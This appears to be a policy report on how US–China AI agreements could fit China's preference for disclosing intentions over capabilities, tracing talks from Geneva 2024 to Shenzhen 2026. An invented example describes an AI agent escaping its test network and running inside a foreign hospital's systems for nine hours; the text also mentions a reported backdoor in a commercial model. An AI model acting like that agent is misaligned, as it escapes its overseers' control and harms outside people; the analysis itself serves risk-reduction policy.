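# Designing US–China AI Risk-Reduction Proposals Around Chinese Transparency Preferences

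## What China means by transparency, and what an AI agreement could ask a state to reveal

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence, and their governments have begun to look for agreements that would make the technology less dangerous to both. The dangers include a terrorist group using an AI model to attack a power grid, operators losing control of an AI system, and one side misjudging what the other's machines are doing in a military crisis. Most of the proposed agreements are confidence-building measures, which are steps, often voluntary, that make states less likely to misread each other but do not limit their forces. They mainly concern frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

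In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. His stated reason, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), was the value of "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the world's first and second AI powers. Within a week both governments had agreed to set up a line for such warnings, the incident channel, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). American texts about the talks often use the term super intelligence, or SI, the Trump administration's name for what Chinese texts call AI.

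"Transparency" can mean transparency of intentions, which is telling others a state's policies and purposes, for instance by pledging not to do something. It can also mean capability disclosure, which is telling others what a state's systems can do or how much it has, such as test scores, computing power or numbers of systems. American analysts tend to want both. *China's Emerging Debate on Military Transparency* (Kardon, 2010) cites a US National Defense University definition under which a state is transparent when outsiders learn enough about its forces to judge whether they fit its declared goals. Chinese officials put intentions first. This difference matters in practice for AI because there is a capability gap between what the two countries' AI systems, chips or data centres can do, and the side that is behind gives away more when both publish their numbers.

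### The Chinese position

In November 2025, China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), the government's first white paper on arms control in twenty years. Its chapter on nuclear weapons sets out general principles on transparency that any proposal to Beijing has to take into account. The chapter says each state should practise transparency voluntarily and in accordance with its "national conditions", taking full account of its security environment and interests. It also says that in the current international situation, "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance", and gives China's no-first-use pledge, a promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, as the best example.

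Beijing argues that nuclear states differ too much in forces, policies and surroundings for any single risk-reduction measure to suit them all, and that preventing crises should come before managing them. It calls it hypocritical to stoke confrontation while asking for risk reduction. *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025), which works from the Chinese text, explains the disagreement with Washington. American officials ask for guardrails and escalation management and expect relations to improve as a result, while Chinese officials want to repair the relationship first so that crises do not arise. An American offer of an emergency line can therefore look to Beijing like an offer to manage a crisis that Washington is producing.

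*Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives a newer and fuller version of the doctrine. In it, the ministry argues that states with different forces will naturally have "different levels and focuses of transparency", and that "inappropriate transparency may also undermine strategic stability". In arms control, strategic stability is a situation in which nobody has much reason to strike first or to race for more weapons. This goes further than the white paper's position that transparency is voluntary, because it implies that a state should refuse destabilising measures, not just that it may.

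Verification means the procedures by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. The ministry also supports verification of nuclear disarmament, provided that the checks are part of a specific treaty and nobody tries to write a universal template for them.

These views are not new. Kardon quotes Chinese officials who in 2009 already called openness about strategic intentions the most basic and important kind, and in May 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported transparency "on a voluntary basis without prejudice to national security."

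Strictly read, these statements cover only nuclear weapons. The white paper's passage on military AI sets no rule about transparency, so applying the doctrine to AI is an inference. The inference seems fair because the AI passage takes the form that the doctrine recommends. The government pledges that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race" and that weapons systems will stay under human control, but it gives no figures.

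China does accept international inspections, however. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 on-site inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 of them at civilian factories. The State Council Information Office says this is more than any other member has received. China has also placed 30 nuclear facilities under International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. International bodies carry out these inspections under treaties that China helped shape or chose to join, and the results do not rank Chinese strength against American strength. AI measures that share these two features may have better prospects than the nuclear record alone suggests.

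### Why a weaker state might keep its numbers to itself

The oldest reason is military, as the Chinese arms control scholar Li Bin explains in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*. After China acquired long-range nuclear weapons in the 1980s, its arsenal stayed so small for years that it could hardly have survived a nuclear strike. China protected it through "quantitative ambiguity," meaning that it did not disclose how many weapons it had. An attacker that had located 20 missiles could hope to destroy the whole arsenal if Beijing had announced that it owned 20, but if Beijing might own 30, the attacker would have to consider that the other ten could be fired back. Li adds that American detection improved until keeping the numbers secret was no longer enough, and that China then turned to submarines and mobile launchers.

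Chinese officers and officials drew a broader rule from this, that transparency favours the strong. Lu Yin, a researcher at China's National Defense University whom Kardon quotes, argued in 2009 that powerful states use openness to deter others and to put pressure on weaker states. A country with overwhelming forces loses little by showing them, since seeing them intimidates others. Beijing Review (2012) argued that weak countries, in turn, can reach their goals by being opaque. It cited the "empty fortress" story from the classic novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, in which Zhuge Liang, the chief minister of a small kingdom, tricks a formidable enemy into believing that an undefended fortress is full of ambushes.

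The Chinese scholars Zhu Mingzhuan and Bo Yan tried to explain why a state that hides its capabilities might still be believed about its intentions. Their paper was written for a workshop described in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chinese Perspectives on Transparency and Security* (2003). The workshop was a Track II dialogue, meaning talks between non-official experts of two countries, who often report to their governments. Zhu and Bo argued that not knowing an adversary's intentions is more dangerous than not knowing its weapons. In their view, concealing capabilities can be prudent, but lying about intentions ruins a state's reputation and so damages its own interests. A declared intention therefore carries some weight even when nobody can check it.

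The Western participants found this hard to accept, and many Western analysts regard no-first-use pledges as propaganda. The Union of Concerned Scientists distinguished accepting an adversary's declaration from gauging its intentions. Access to the adversary's military academies, officers and policy conferences can show whether the people who would carry out a policy believe in it. Transparency of intentions can therefore involve more than a published sentence, although it then demands more of the disclosing state.

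Another motive is historical. Wu (2025), in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, traces Chinese suspicion to the nuclear test bans. The United States had carried out 1,050 tests and China 45 when the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 in effect froze both totals, leaving China with less advanced warhead technology. Chinese leaders came to see arms control as something superpowers impose on others once they have what they need. Li describes a similar experience with scientific exchanges. In the early 1990s China showed American scientists its nuclear weapons laboratory and test site, and Washington then withdrew its promise of a return visit to Nevada. Later in the decade a congressional inquiry, the Cox Report, accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories stopped. These are Chinese scholars'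 accounts of a dispute with two sides, but they help explain why China responds to offers of mutual openness by asking whether the other side will follow through.

The argument that secrecy helps nuclear forces survive applies poorly to AI. Learning a language model's test score would not let a rival destroy it in a first strike, and a company can copy a model far more easily than an army can copy a missile. But a rival could use such information to apply economic pressure. If Washington knew exactly how many advanced chips China's laboratories had and how far they fell short, it could aim its export controls better. In the white paper, Beijing already complains of a "small yard with high fences", its opponents' policy of closely guarding a few key technologies. The argument that openness favours the strong therefore still applies to AI for as long as China is behind in computing power, even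 where the original nuclear logic does not.

### The rival reading: secrecy that hides a build-up

Critics of the Chinese position point to the nuclear buildup behind the secrecy. Wu reports estimates that China's stockpile grew from around 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025, and satellite images showed three new fields with 320 missile silos. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the stockpile at about 600, and the Swedish institute SIPRI puts it at 620, according to *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026). Both are outside estimates because Beijing publishes no figure of its own. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) notes that the US Defense Department expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 and that many in Washington see "a sprint toward parity".

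On this view, China talks about its intentions to avoid discussing its capabilities. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, observes that the Chinese government did not answer Western questions about its growing arsenal in the white paper. Mokry expects Beijing to keep combining selective openness with strict secrecy about capabilities, which lets it appear responsible while avoiding mutual constraints.

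If China hides its numbers because it is weak, it should hide less as it grows stronger, as Kardon predicted in 2010. The evidence so far is mixed. China's nuclear arsenal has more than doubled, and China now displays more of it but still publishes no count. In September 2025 it paraded land-, sea- and air-based nuclear missiles together for the first time, and the Foreign Ministry's 2026 treaty report lists the parade under transparency and confidence-building. The parade was the kind of openness Kardon called pageantry, since it showed the public the missiles but not how many China has.

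Among Chinese scholars, Wu replies that China's nuclear establishment still doubts whether its forces would survive, because the United States is getting better at finding and intercepting them, and Li makes the same point about American missile defence. Zhang reads the Chinese sources as showing that leaders have always sized the force according to whom they regard as the main adversary, which now means the United States. Rust cautions that an abrupt end to Chinese secrecy would not necessarily be a good sign, since it might mean that Beijing was giving up its defensive posture. Secrecy has drawbacks even if all of this is right. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) connects China's July 2026 missile test in the Pacific with continuing uncertainty about why the arsenal is growing, and Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the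 Nuclear Knot*, describes a nuclear relationship shaped more by widening gaps in perception than by deliberate design.

Weakness seems to explain Chinese secrecy in the 1980s well, but Chinese secrecy today only in part. Wu, who is not hostile to China, thinks it should now revise its beliefs and give more weight to reassurance. A few signs suggest that China's position can change. American and Chinese officials discussed reciprocal visits to nuclear sites in 2026, and China raised the idea first, according to a single unnamed source in a report carried by CNA (*US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites*, 2026). Jiang (2026), a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, has called for bilateral dialogues among the United States, Russia and China "to enhance nuclear transparency". Both readings imply that an AI proposal made now would probably fail if it were built on published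 capability figures. They differ on whether such a proposal would have a better chance if Washington offered reassurance.

### What an AI agreement could ask for

"Transparency" is too broad a term for drafting. An AI agreement could ask a state for at least seven kinds of information, some much more revealing than others. The table lists them from least to most revealing.

| Kind of information | What the state tells | Example |
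|---|---|---|
| Intentions | What it will or will not do, and for what purpose | A pledge that no AI system will decide on a nuclear launch |
| Rules and policies | The laws and standing instructions that bind its own companies and agencies | A law that forbids the release of an untested frontier model |
| Procedures followed | What officials or companies did in a given case | A notice that a named model went through the legal tests in May |
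| Incidents | What went wrong, when, and who may be at risk | A warning that an AI agent has broken into a foreign bank |
| Safeguards | How it prevents misuse, theft or loss of control | A description of the filter that blocks requests about pathogens |
| Capability levels | How well a model performs dangerous or valuable tasks | The share of hacking tasks that a model completes |
| Computing power and training runs | The hardware it has and how it used it | The number of chips in a data centre |

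In an invented example of these steps, a company has built a frontier model called Heron. Its home government is negotiating with a rival government, which wants to know how far behind Heron's builders are.

Suppose the home government makes a declaration of intent, a public statement of what a state will or will not do, with no arrangement for checking it. If it promises never to use AI against the rival's power grid, the promise reveals nothing about Heron, not even that it exists. Publishing the home country's rules reveals a little more, because the rival learns which dangers the home government takes seriously and what its companies must do about them. If a law applies only above a certain amount of training computation, the rival can also guess what size of model the lawmakers expected.

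Disclosing procedures starts to reveal facts about Heron itself. If the home government reports that Heron spent six weeks in testing and that a named official approved its release, the rival learns that the model exists, roughly when its builders finished it, and that the testing office can handle such a model. This step suits procedural reciprocity, in which both states owe the same procedure even if one is stronger, and neither has to reveal the difference in strength. Both could promise six weeks of tests without disclosing the results. This step also includes a regulator's assurance, which is a statement by a state authority that a model met its requirements, given without the test results. How much an assurance reveals depends on the requirements. If the law bans every model above a certain danger level, the rival can infer from an assurance that Heron is not above that level.

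An incident report differs from other disclosures because the state doesn't choose its timing. Suppose an agent running on Heron leaves its test network, gets into a hospital's computers abroad, and runs for nine hours before engineers stop it. The home government sends a warning through the incident channel. The rival can then protect its own hospitals, as intended, but it also learns that Heron can break into a hospital network and that its operators took nine hours to stop the agent. A warning limited to the time, target and remedy would reveal less than a full account of the cause.

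Disclosing safeguards reveals more because they stay in place. Once the rival has read how Heron's filters work, how its builders monitor it and where they store its trained parameters, the rival knows which protections to copy and, if it is hostile, which to attack.

Disclosing capability levels reveals the gap between the two states' models. The least revealing form is a threshold statement, a yes-or-no answer to whether a model has passed an agreed danger level that leaves out its score. If the level is 50 hacking tasks out of 100, the rival learns from a "yes" that Heron solved at least 50. If the state instead discloses a full score of 62, and the rival's own model solves 80, the rival learns that it is ahead by 18 tasks and can follow that lead from one model to the next.

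Data on the training run also help the rival make predictions. If Heron took 2.6 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train on 60,000 chips over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), each chip averaged about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If the rival's chips average 1.5 × 10¹⁵ in similar runs, the home country's chips do about a third as much work per second. The rival can use these figures to estimate the quality of the home country's hardware, the likely size of Heron's successor, and how long a tighter export control would delay it.

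The order is only approximate, because how much a disclosure reveals also depends on how detailed it is. A detailed incident report, for example, can reveal more than a vague account of safeguards. The incident channel is in the middle of the table. Bessent said in November 2026 that the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Comparing assessment methods would disclose procedures, but exchanging results would disclose capability levels, where Chinese doctrine gives the most reason to expect a refusal.

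### Who receives the information

How much a state gives up by revealing a fact depends on who receives it. Heron's score of 62 could go to the home country's regulator, the rival state, an international body, or the public.

If only the home regulator sees the score, the home government can still act on it, but the rival has to trust the regulator's word unless somebody leaks the result. A confidential report to the rival state gives the rival the full benefit of the score and puts the home state at the full strategic disadvantage, but keeps the score from everyone else. An international body could instead receive the score, check how the home country obtained it, and tell the rival only that Heron's builders had kept the agreement. Chemical weapons inspections show that Beijing can accept such an intermediary, though the civilian plants inspected are much less sensitive than a frontier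 model. Publication cannot be undone, and it gives the score to everyone, including the rival and non-state actors such as terrorists.

For intentions, the preference is the opposite. A pledge gains from a wide audience because a state that breaks it loses face before everyone who heard it, which is the mechanism Zhu and Bo rely on. A secret pledge to one rival is worth much less. China's existing practice roughly follows this pattern. It publishes its policies in white papers, notifies selected governments of some missile launches, opens certain sites to international inspectors, and keeps its warhead count secret.

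Several of the strongest Chinese AI models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. Any American laboratory can therefore measure these models' capabilities without asking permission, which has no parallel in nuclear arms control. Unreleased models remain hidden, as do the chips and training runs behind all the models and whatever either country's armed forces are building.

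## What China has accepted and refused in AI talks

Beijing wrote its transparency doctrine for nuclear weapons, and there have been few official US–China contacts on AI to test it against. Officials held dedicated AI talks in May 2024 and September 2026, and the presidents discussed AI at several summits. Over that period, China accepted pledges about human control and an emergency line for AI incidents. It objected to American export controls and to American companies' calls to slow AI development. In the published accounts, neither government asks the other for test scores or chip counts, so the prediction that China would refuse to disclose its AI capabilities is untested.

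### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments' experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) reported that the Americans stressed safe and trustworthy systems and raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". According to the Chinese account in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), China's delegation wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and protested against American restrictions on China's AI sector. The meeting ended without decisions or a joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

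In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, blames mismatched delegations, writing that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Geopolitechs identifies Yang Tao, who led the Chinese side, as head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, which fits this account. But the White House also listed China's science ministry, industry ministry and internet regulator among the delegation. The Chinese side therefore probably had some technical knowledge, which would mean that Beijing chose to spend the meeting on politics.

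Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). China's state news agency, Xinhua, published the same point in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024). The leaders also called for prudence in developing military AI and noted that each country had co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024).

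China's choices in 2024 closely match its nuclear doctrine. It declined to negotiate on technical risks while export controls remained in place, and it accepted a statement of intentions that revealed nothing about its forces. But the match is weaker evidence of the doctrine's influence than it looks, because the United States accepted the same statement and gave up just as little.

### The restart under Trump

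The official dialogue then lapsed for two years. Donald Trump and Xi said after their 2025 meeting in Busan, South Korea, that they would pursue cooperation on AI, but officials did not meet on the subject. When Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, the two presidents agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue. The Chinese announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. On the American side, Bessent said the talks were meant to keep non-state actors from getting powerful models. He expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks.

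The talks started after about eighteen weeks. In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report, based on five unnamed sources, that Bessent would lead the American delegation in September. He met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, also took part (The Straits Times, *US Treasury’s Bessent and China’s He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit*, 2026). Bessent afterwards called the talks successful but gave no details beyond an agreement to meet again (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026).

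The Chinese Commerce Ministry said slightly more four days later. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson called the New York session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, and placed it within the eighth round of those consultations. The ministry's statement treated the session as part of the trade talks and did not mention Geneva.

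Xi then made a state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September. Both governments announced the incident channel and a standing dialogue on AI, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications. The two governments issued separate accounts. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence and that the dialogue would next meet "by November". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used the term "AI" and said the next round would be "in November".

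### Did the November round take place?

No public account of a separate round has appeared. Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted nine days after the summit that neither government had explained how this would work.

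Perhaps officials treated the summit itself as the November round, met without announcing it, or let the date slip. The lack of an announcement is a little suspicious because the trade side did publicise its meetings. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced the first session of the new Board of Trade, a body for negotiating tariff cuts, held by video on 13 November. If the ministry had also hosted an AI round that month, it could easily have mentioned that round too. Until one of the governments publishes something, a proposal should not assume that a regular working dialogue already exists.

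Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Decisions on the import duty cuts and the tariff truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, are also pending until that meeting.

### What trade negotiators do to the agenda

Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva talks, where Yang Tao sat opposite Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House. The leads in 2026, He, Bessent and Greer, all handle economic relations. The US seems to have chosen Bessent and Greer because they already dealt with Beijing. A senior official told Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, that the two were "the point guys on China".

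Because of this arrangement, AI is on the same agenda as tariffs and rare earths, so negotiators can trade a concession on one for a concession on another. This probably suits Beijing, which raised export controls in Geneva but could not get them discussed as part of a safety agreement. However, a collapse of the tariff truce could end the AI dialogue too.

Trade negotiators also bring their own priorities. Bessent had warned that criminals or states could use AI to attack American banks at scale, and his emphasis on non-state actors and incident warnings fits a finance minister's worries. Loss of control over AI systems, which scientists in both countries discuss at length, is further from a treasury's usual concerns.

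Neither lead negotiator fully controls what the other side wants most. The US Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, issues the chip restrictions, and Bessent had spoken openly of his differences with Lutnick over them before playing these down in November. China's internet regulator and industry ministry attended the Geneva talks, but Beijing has not said whether they took part in New York. Without agencies like these, the talks can establish points of contact, but an agreement on how to test models would need people who test them.

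### What Chinese scholars propose

Beijing has published no agenda of its own for the dialogue. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, criticizes this in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Xiao writes that China keeps asking for substantive technical talks but has not said what it wants from them, so the United States has shaped most of the proposed items. This is an unusually direct complaint from a scholar at a leading state university. Without an official agenda, anyone looking for Chinese preferences on AI has to rely heavily on scholars. Their views are not government policy, but officials read them, and their proposals overlap a good deal.

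In May 2026 Xiao called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and asked for narrow topics where the risks are clearly shared, such as comparing terminology, exchanging methods for evaluating safety, and running joint or parallel exercises on AI emergencies. Xiao's centre and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of a Track II dialogue on AI since October 2019 and have already issued three reports on what each side means by its terms. Shared definitions matter because a warning about a "loss of control" is of little use if the recipient understands the phrase differently.

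By September Xiao had a fuller programme, based on three categories of risk from the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review of the field. Xiao thinks misuse by non-state actors offers the clearest opening for cooperation. The two governments could name kinds of critical infrastructure that deserve protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. For malfunctions of frontier models, a technical working group would meet regularly to compare evaluation methods, pre-release testing and incident reporting. Xiao expects the least political friction over wider social effects, such as harm to children and lost jobs.

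Xiao's practical advice is mostly about getting the talks to happen. Xiao suggests starting with designated contact points in the relevant agencies and letting these grow into a crisis mechanism as trust improves. Under the proposal, scientists could meet safely online or in third countries, without fear of being denied a visa later for attending. Both governments would also avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue.

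Washington has since ignored that last condition. The Commerce Department tightened access to advanced chips on 16 November, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, and Trump and Xi met three days later anyway. Chinese leaders therefore seem to object to the timing of such measures without making it a condition for attending. The summit is weak evidence, though, because Xi was hosting a regional gathering and had his own reasons to want it to succeed. Working-level talks are easier to cancel quietly, and nobody has explained what happened to the November round.

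Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the same Tsinghua centre, is more cautious about military matters. In an essay for Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Sun argues that nuclear forces are too sensitive for mutual transparency in the near term, and that low trust and the difficulty of verification are further obstacles. Sun therefore proposes that the two countries build on the Lima principle before their armed forces attempt technical cooperation. Sun would bring in Britain, France, Russia and the UN, and have experts break nuclear operations into steps, identify the risks AI adds at each one, and agree on red lines. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

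Cai Cuihong, deputy director of an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, comes closest to saying what China would refuse. Cai favours mutual exchange on incident reports, evaluation methods and red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), but says China would not accept being "folded passively into" risk-assessment or compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Cai also warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange, and wants developing countries to have a say.

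These scholars are willing to discuss how each country tests its models, which goes beyond stating intentions, but they do not propose that the countries exchange test results. They object most strongly to the United States writing the rules. A proposal that left out capability figures could therefore still fail if Washington drafted the standard and invited Beijing to comply.

### American reluctance

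The US also has reasons to keep the talks narrow. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His administration had already cited the race with China in rejecting AI companies' appeals to slow development. The Chinese Foreign Ministry rejected the same appeals that month and warned against "fear-mongering".

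The clearest refusal in the record came from the United States, which turned down a "chips for safety" deal in 2024. The deal would have eased chip controls, as Chinese negotiators wanted, in exchange for Chinese safety commitments. Singer, who supports the dialogue, thinks Washington should turn down such a deal again. Bessent likewise said after Shenzhen that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

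American specialists also want limits on disclosure. Singer advises both governments not to share how they prompt models to reveal sensitive data, or the specialist biological knowledge they feed into models. He wants AI companies involved so that conversations about testing do not give away trade secrets. These reasons differ from China's. The United States, as the leader, fears that rivals will copy its methods, while China fears that they will measure its weakness. Both concerns lead to rather similar texts, which include general procedures and omit detailed results.

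Xiao sees contradictions on both sides. Washington says it wants to discuss shared risks but also treats Chinese AI as a strategic threat. After the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in 2026, American politicians accused Chinese firms of training their systems on the outputs of American ones, and Bessent floated sanctions against those firms. Meanwhile, Chinese authorities reported what they called a backdoor in Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude.

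### Doctrine, bargaining position or passing weakness

China's preference for talking about intentions has at least three possible explanations, each with different implications for drafting a proposal.

China's transparency preference may be a settled doctrine. Officials have defended it in similar words since at least 2009, and the Lima and Shenzhen pledges fit it. If so, drafters should leave capabilities out of their proposals. Yet Chinese institutions already disclose some AI capabilities when they choose to. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, has run its own evaluations for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's. This is compatible with the doctrine, which requires only that transparency be voluntary, but it suggests that China objects to compulsion and comparison rather than to disclosing test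 results as such.

China's refusals could instead be a bargaining position. China protested against export controls in Geneva, now discusses AI in a trade forum, and has published no agenda that would reveal what it might settle for. If so, Beijing might disclose more in exchange for access to chips. The events of 2026 fit this only partly, because China accepted the incident channel and the Shenzhen understanding without any relief on chips. It gave up little in doing so, however, and may be holding back larger concessions. Chip access may also be becoming less attractive to Beijing. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own.

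A third possibility is that China's reluctance can fade as its position changes. Wu Riqiang argued in 2025 that China's reluctance about nuclear risk reduction comes from its history as the weaker party. If so, the same reasoning applies to AI. As Chinese models catch up, a published comparison becomes less embarrassing and less useful to an opponent.

China agreed to more in 2026 than in 2024, and over the same period its models came closer to the American ones. Xiao describes the shock in Silicon Valley at how near Kimi K3 was to the frontier. But in those two years a different American president also came in who wanted agreements, trade officials took over the talks, and AI systems became much better at finding security flaws, which gave both governments a worry they had not had in Geneva. Any of these changes could explain why China agreed to the incident channel, even if its confidence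 had not risen. The nuclear record is also discouraging, because China has remained secretive about its arsenal through a large build-up.

China's transparency preferences may well differ by type of information, because its position is fairly strong in models and much weaker in computing power. If China's openness depends on its confidence, it would probably become more open about test results years before it does so about hardware.

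The exchange on testing methods that Bessent announced should reveal more about China's motives than another summit pledge would. If doctrine determines what China discloses, its officials will describe their testing procedures but not share results, whatever Washington offers. If they are bargaining, they will hint that results are available and raise chip controls in the same meeting. If growing confidence explains China's choices, its laboratories may start to volunteer results for models that compare well, without any deal, while the government stays silent about data centres.

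## Declarations of intent

A declaration of intent is probably the easiest thing an American negotiator could ask of Beijing. It reveals nothing about models, chips or weapons, and the weaker side gives up no more than the stronger one. A government can also make one alone and when it chooses, which meets the Chinese condition that transparency be voluntary. Beijing is proud of its record of declaring its intentions, and in the 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office credits China with the most stable and predictable policy of any nuclear-weapon state.

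Pledges also provide information about intent, which capability figures do not. A test score can show that a model is able to break into a power grid, but not whether the government that controls it plans to do so. However, a government planning an attack can publish the same pledge as one that is not.

### The Lima sentence

Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement came out of the Geneva talks that May, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The White House said the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use ...".

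Beijing published two accounts on the same morning, three and a half hours apart. The first, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the same words except that the presidents "stressed" the need. The second, the ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), uses "affirmed" and lists the sentence among the meeting's "common understandings". Officials had evidently settled the wording beforehand.

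The accounts differ more on a second sentence, about military AI in general, which the first Chinese account omits. In the American version, the leaders want each country to develop military AI in a prudent and responsible "manner", while the second Chinese account has "attitude". A commitment to have a certain attitude is easier to keep than a commitment to act in a certain manner, although a translator may have picked the word without much thought.

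The main sentence requires very little. "Maintain" implies that both countries already have human control, so neither has to change anything. "Human" leaves open which human, and how many. "The decision to use" covers the last step and none of the earlier ones, such as reading the sensors, judging whether an attack is real and ranking possible responses. The sentence doesn't mention AI, which appears only in the surrounding paragraph. Neither government added a date, a way of checking compliance or a penalty.

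Qi (2026), who teaches international relations at Peking University, writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that the problem is larger than "controlling the button" because AI sits at many points inside the systems through which people and machines reach strategic decisions. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, describes Chinese military interest in AI for early warning, command and control, and decision-making, in both conventional and nuclear forces. Suppose a warning system wrongly reports 40 incoming missiles, recommends retaliation and leaves a president six minutes to answer. If the president says yes, the country has still kept its Lima promise, because a human made the decision.

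Sullivan was similarly modest about it. In the White House transcript, he says he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. He described a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with strong AI industries might be unable to agree on anything in this area. He thought they had to start with basic principles and build from there.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

In a CNBC interview reported by AsiaOne, Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in three different ways. He said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that SI must not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that neither country should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

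These promises differ. The first covers every military decision but requires only human involvement, which is less than control. The second bans autonomy, but only in major actions. The third applies only to the moment of launch, so machines could run the operation from then on.

In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions. It presents the AI remark as Xi's own view of what both countries should do. It does report that the two sides "agreed" on an action plan for the relationship, so the omission of "agreed" from the AI passage was probably deliberate.

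Xi had already used the phrase at the White House on 24 September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). His foreign minister, Wang Yi, used it again in October when speaking about AI development in general, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Perhaps Xi repeated a standard line in Shenzhen and Bessent described it as an agreement about war.

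The leaders may also have said more in the room than Beijing published. The first Chinese account of Lima left out a sentence too, but the fuller text followed within hours, whereas the silence that Udinmwen noted after Shenzhen had lasted more than a week. Trump's remarks don't suggest that detailed rules are coming. At the Shenzhen talks he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

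Four invented cases show how much the choice of words matters.

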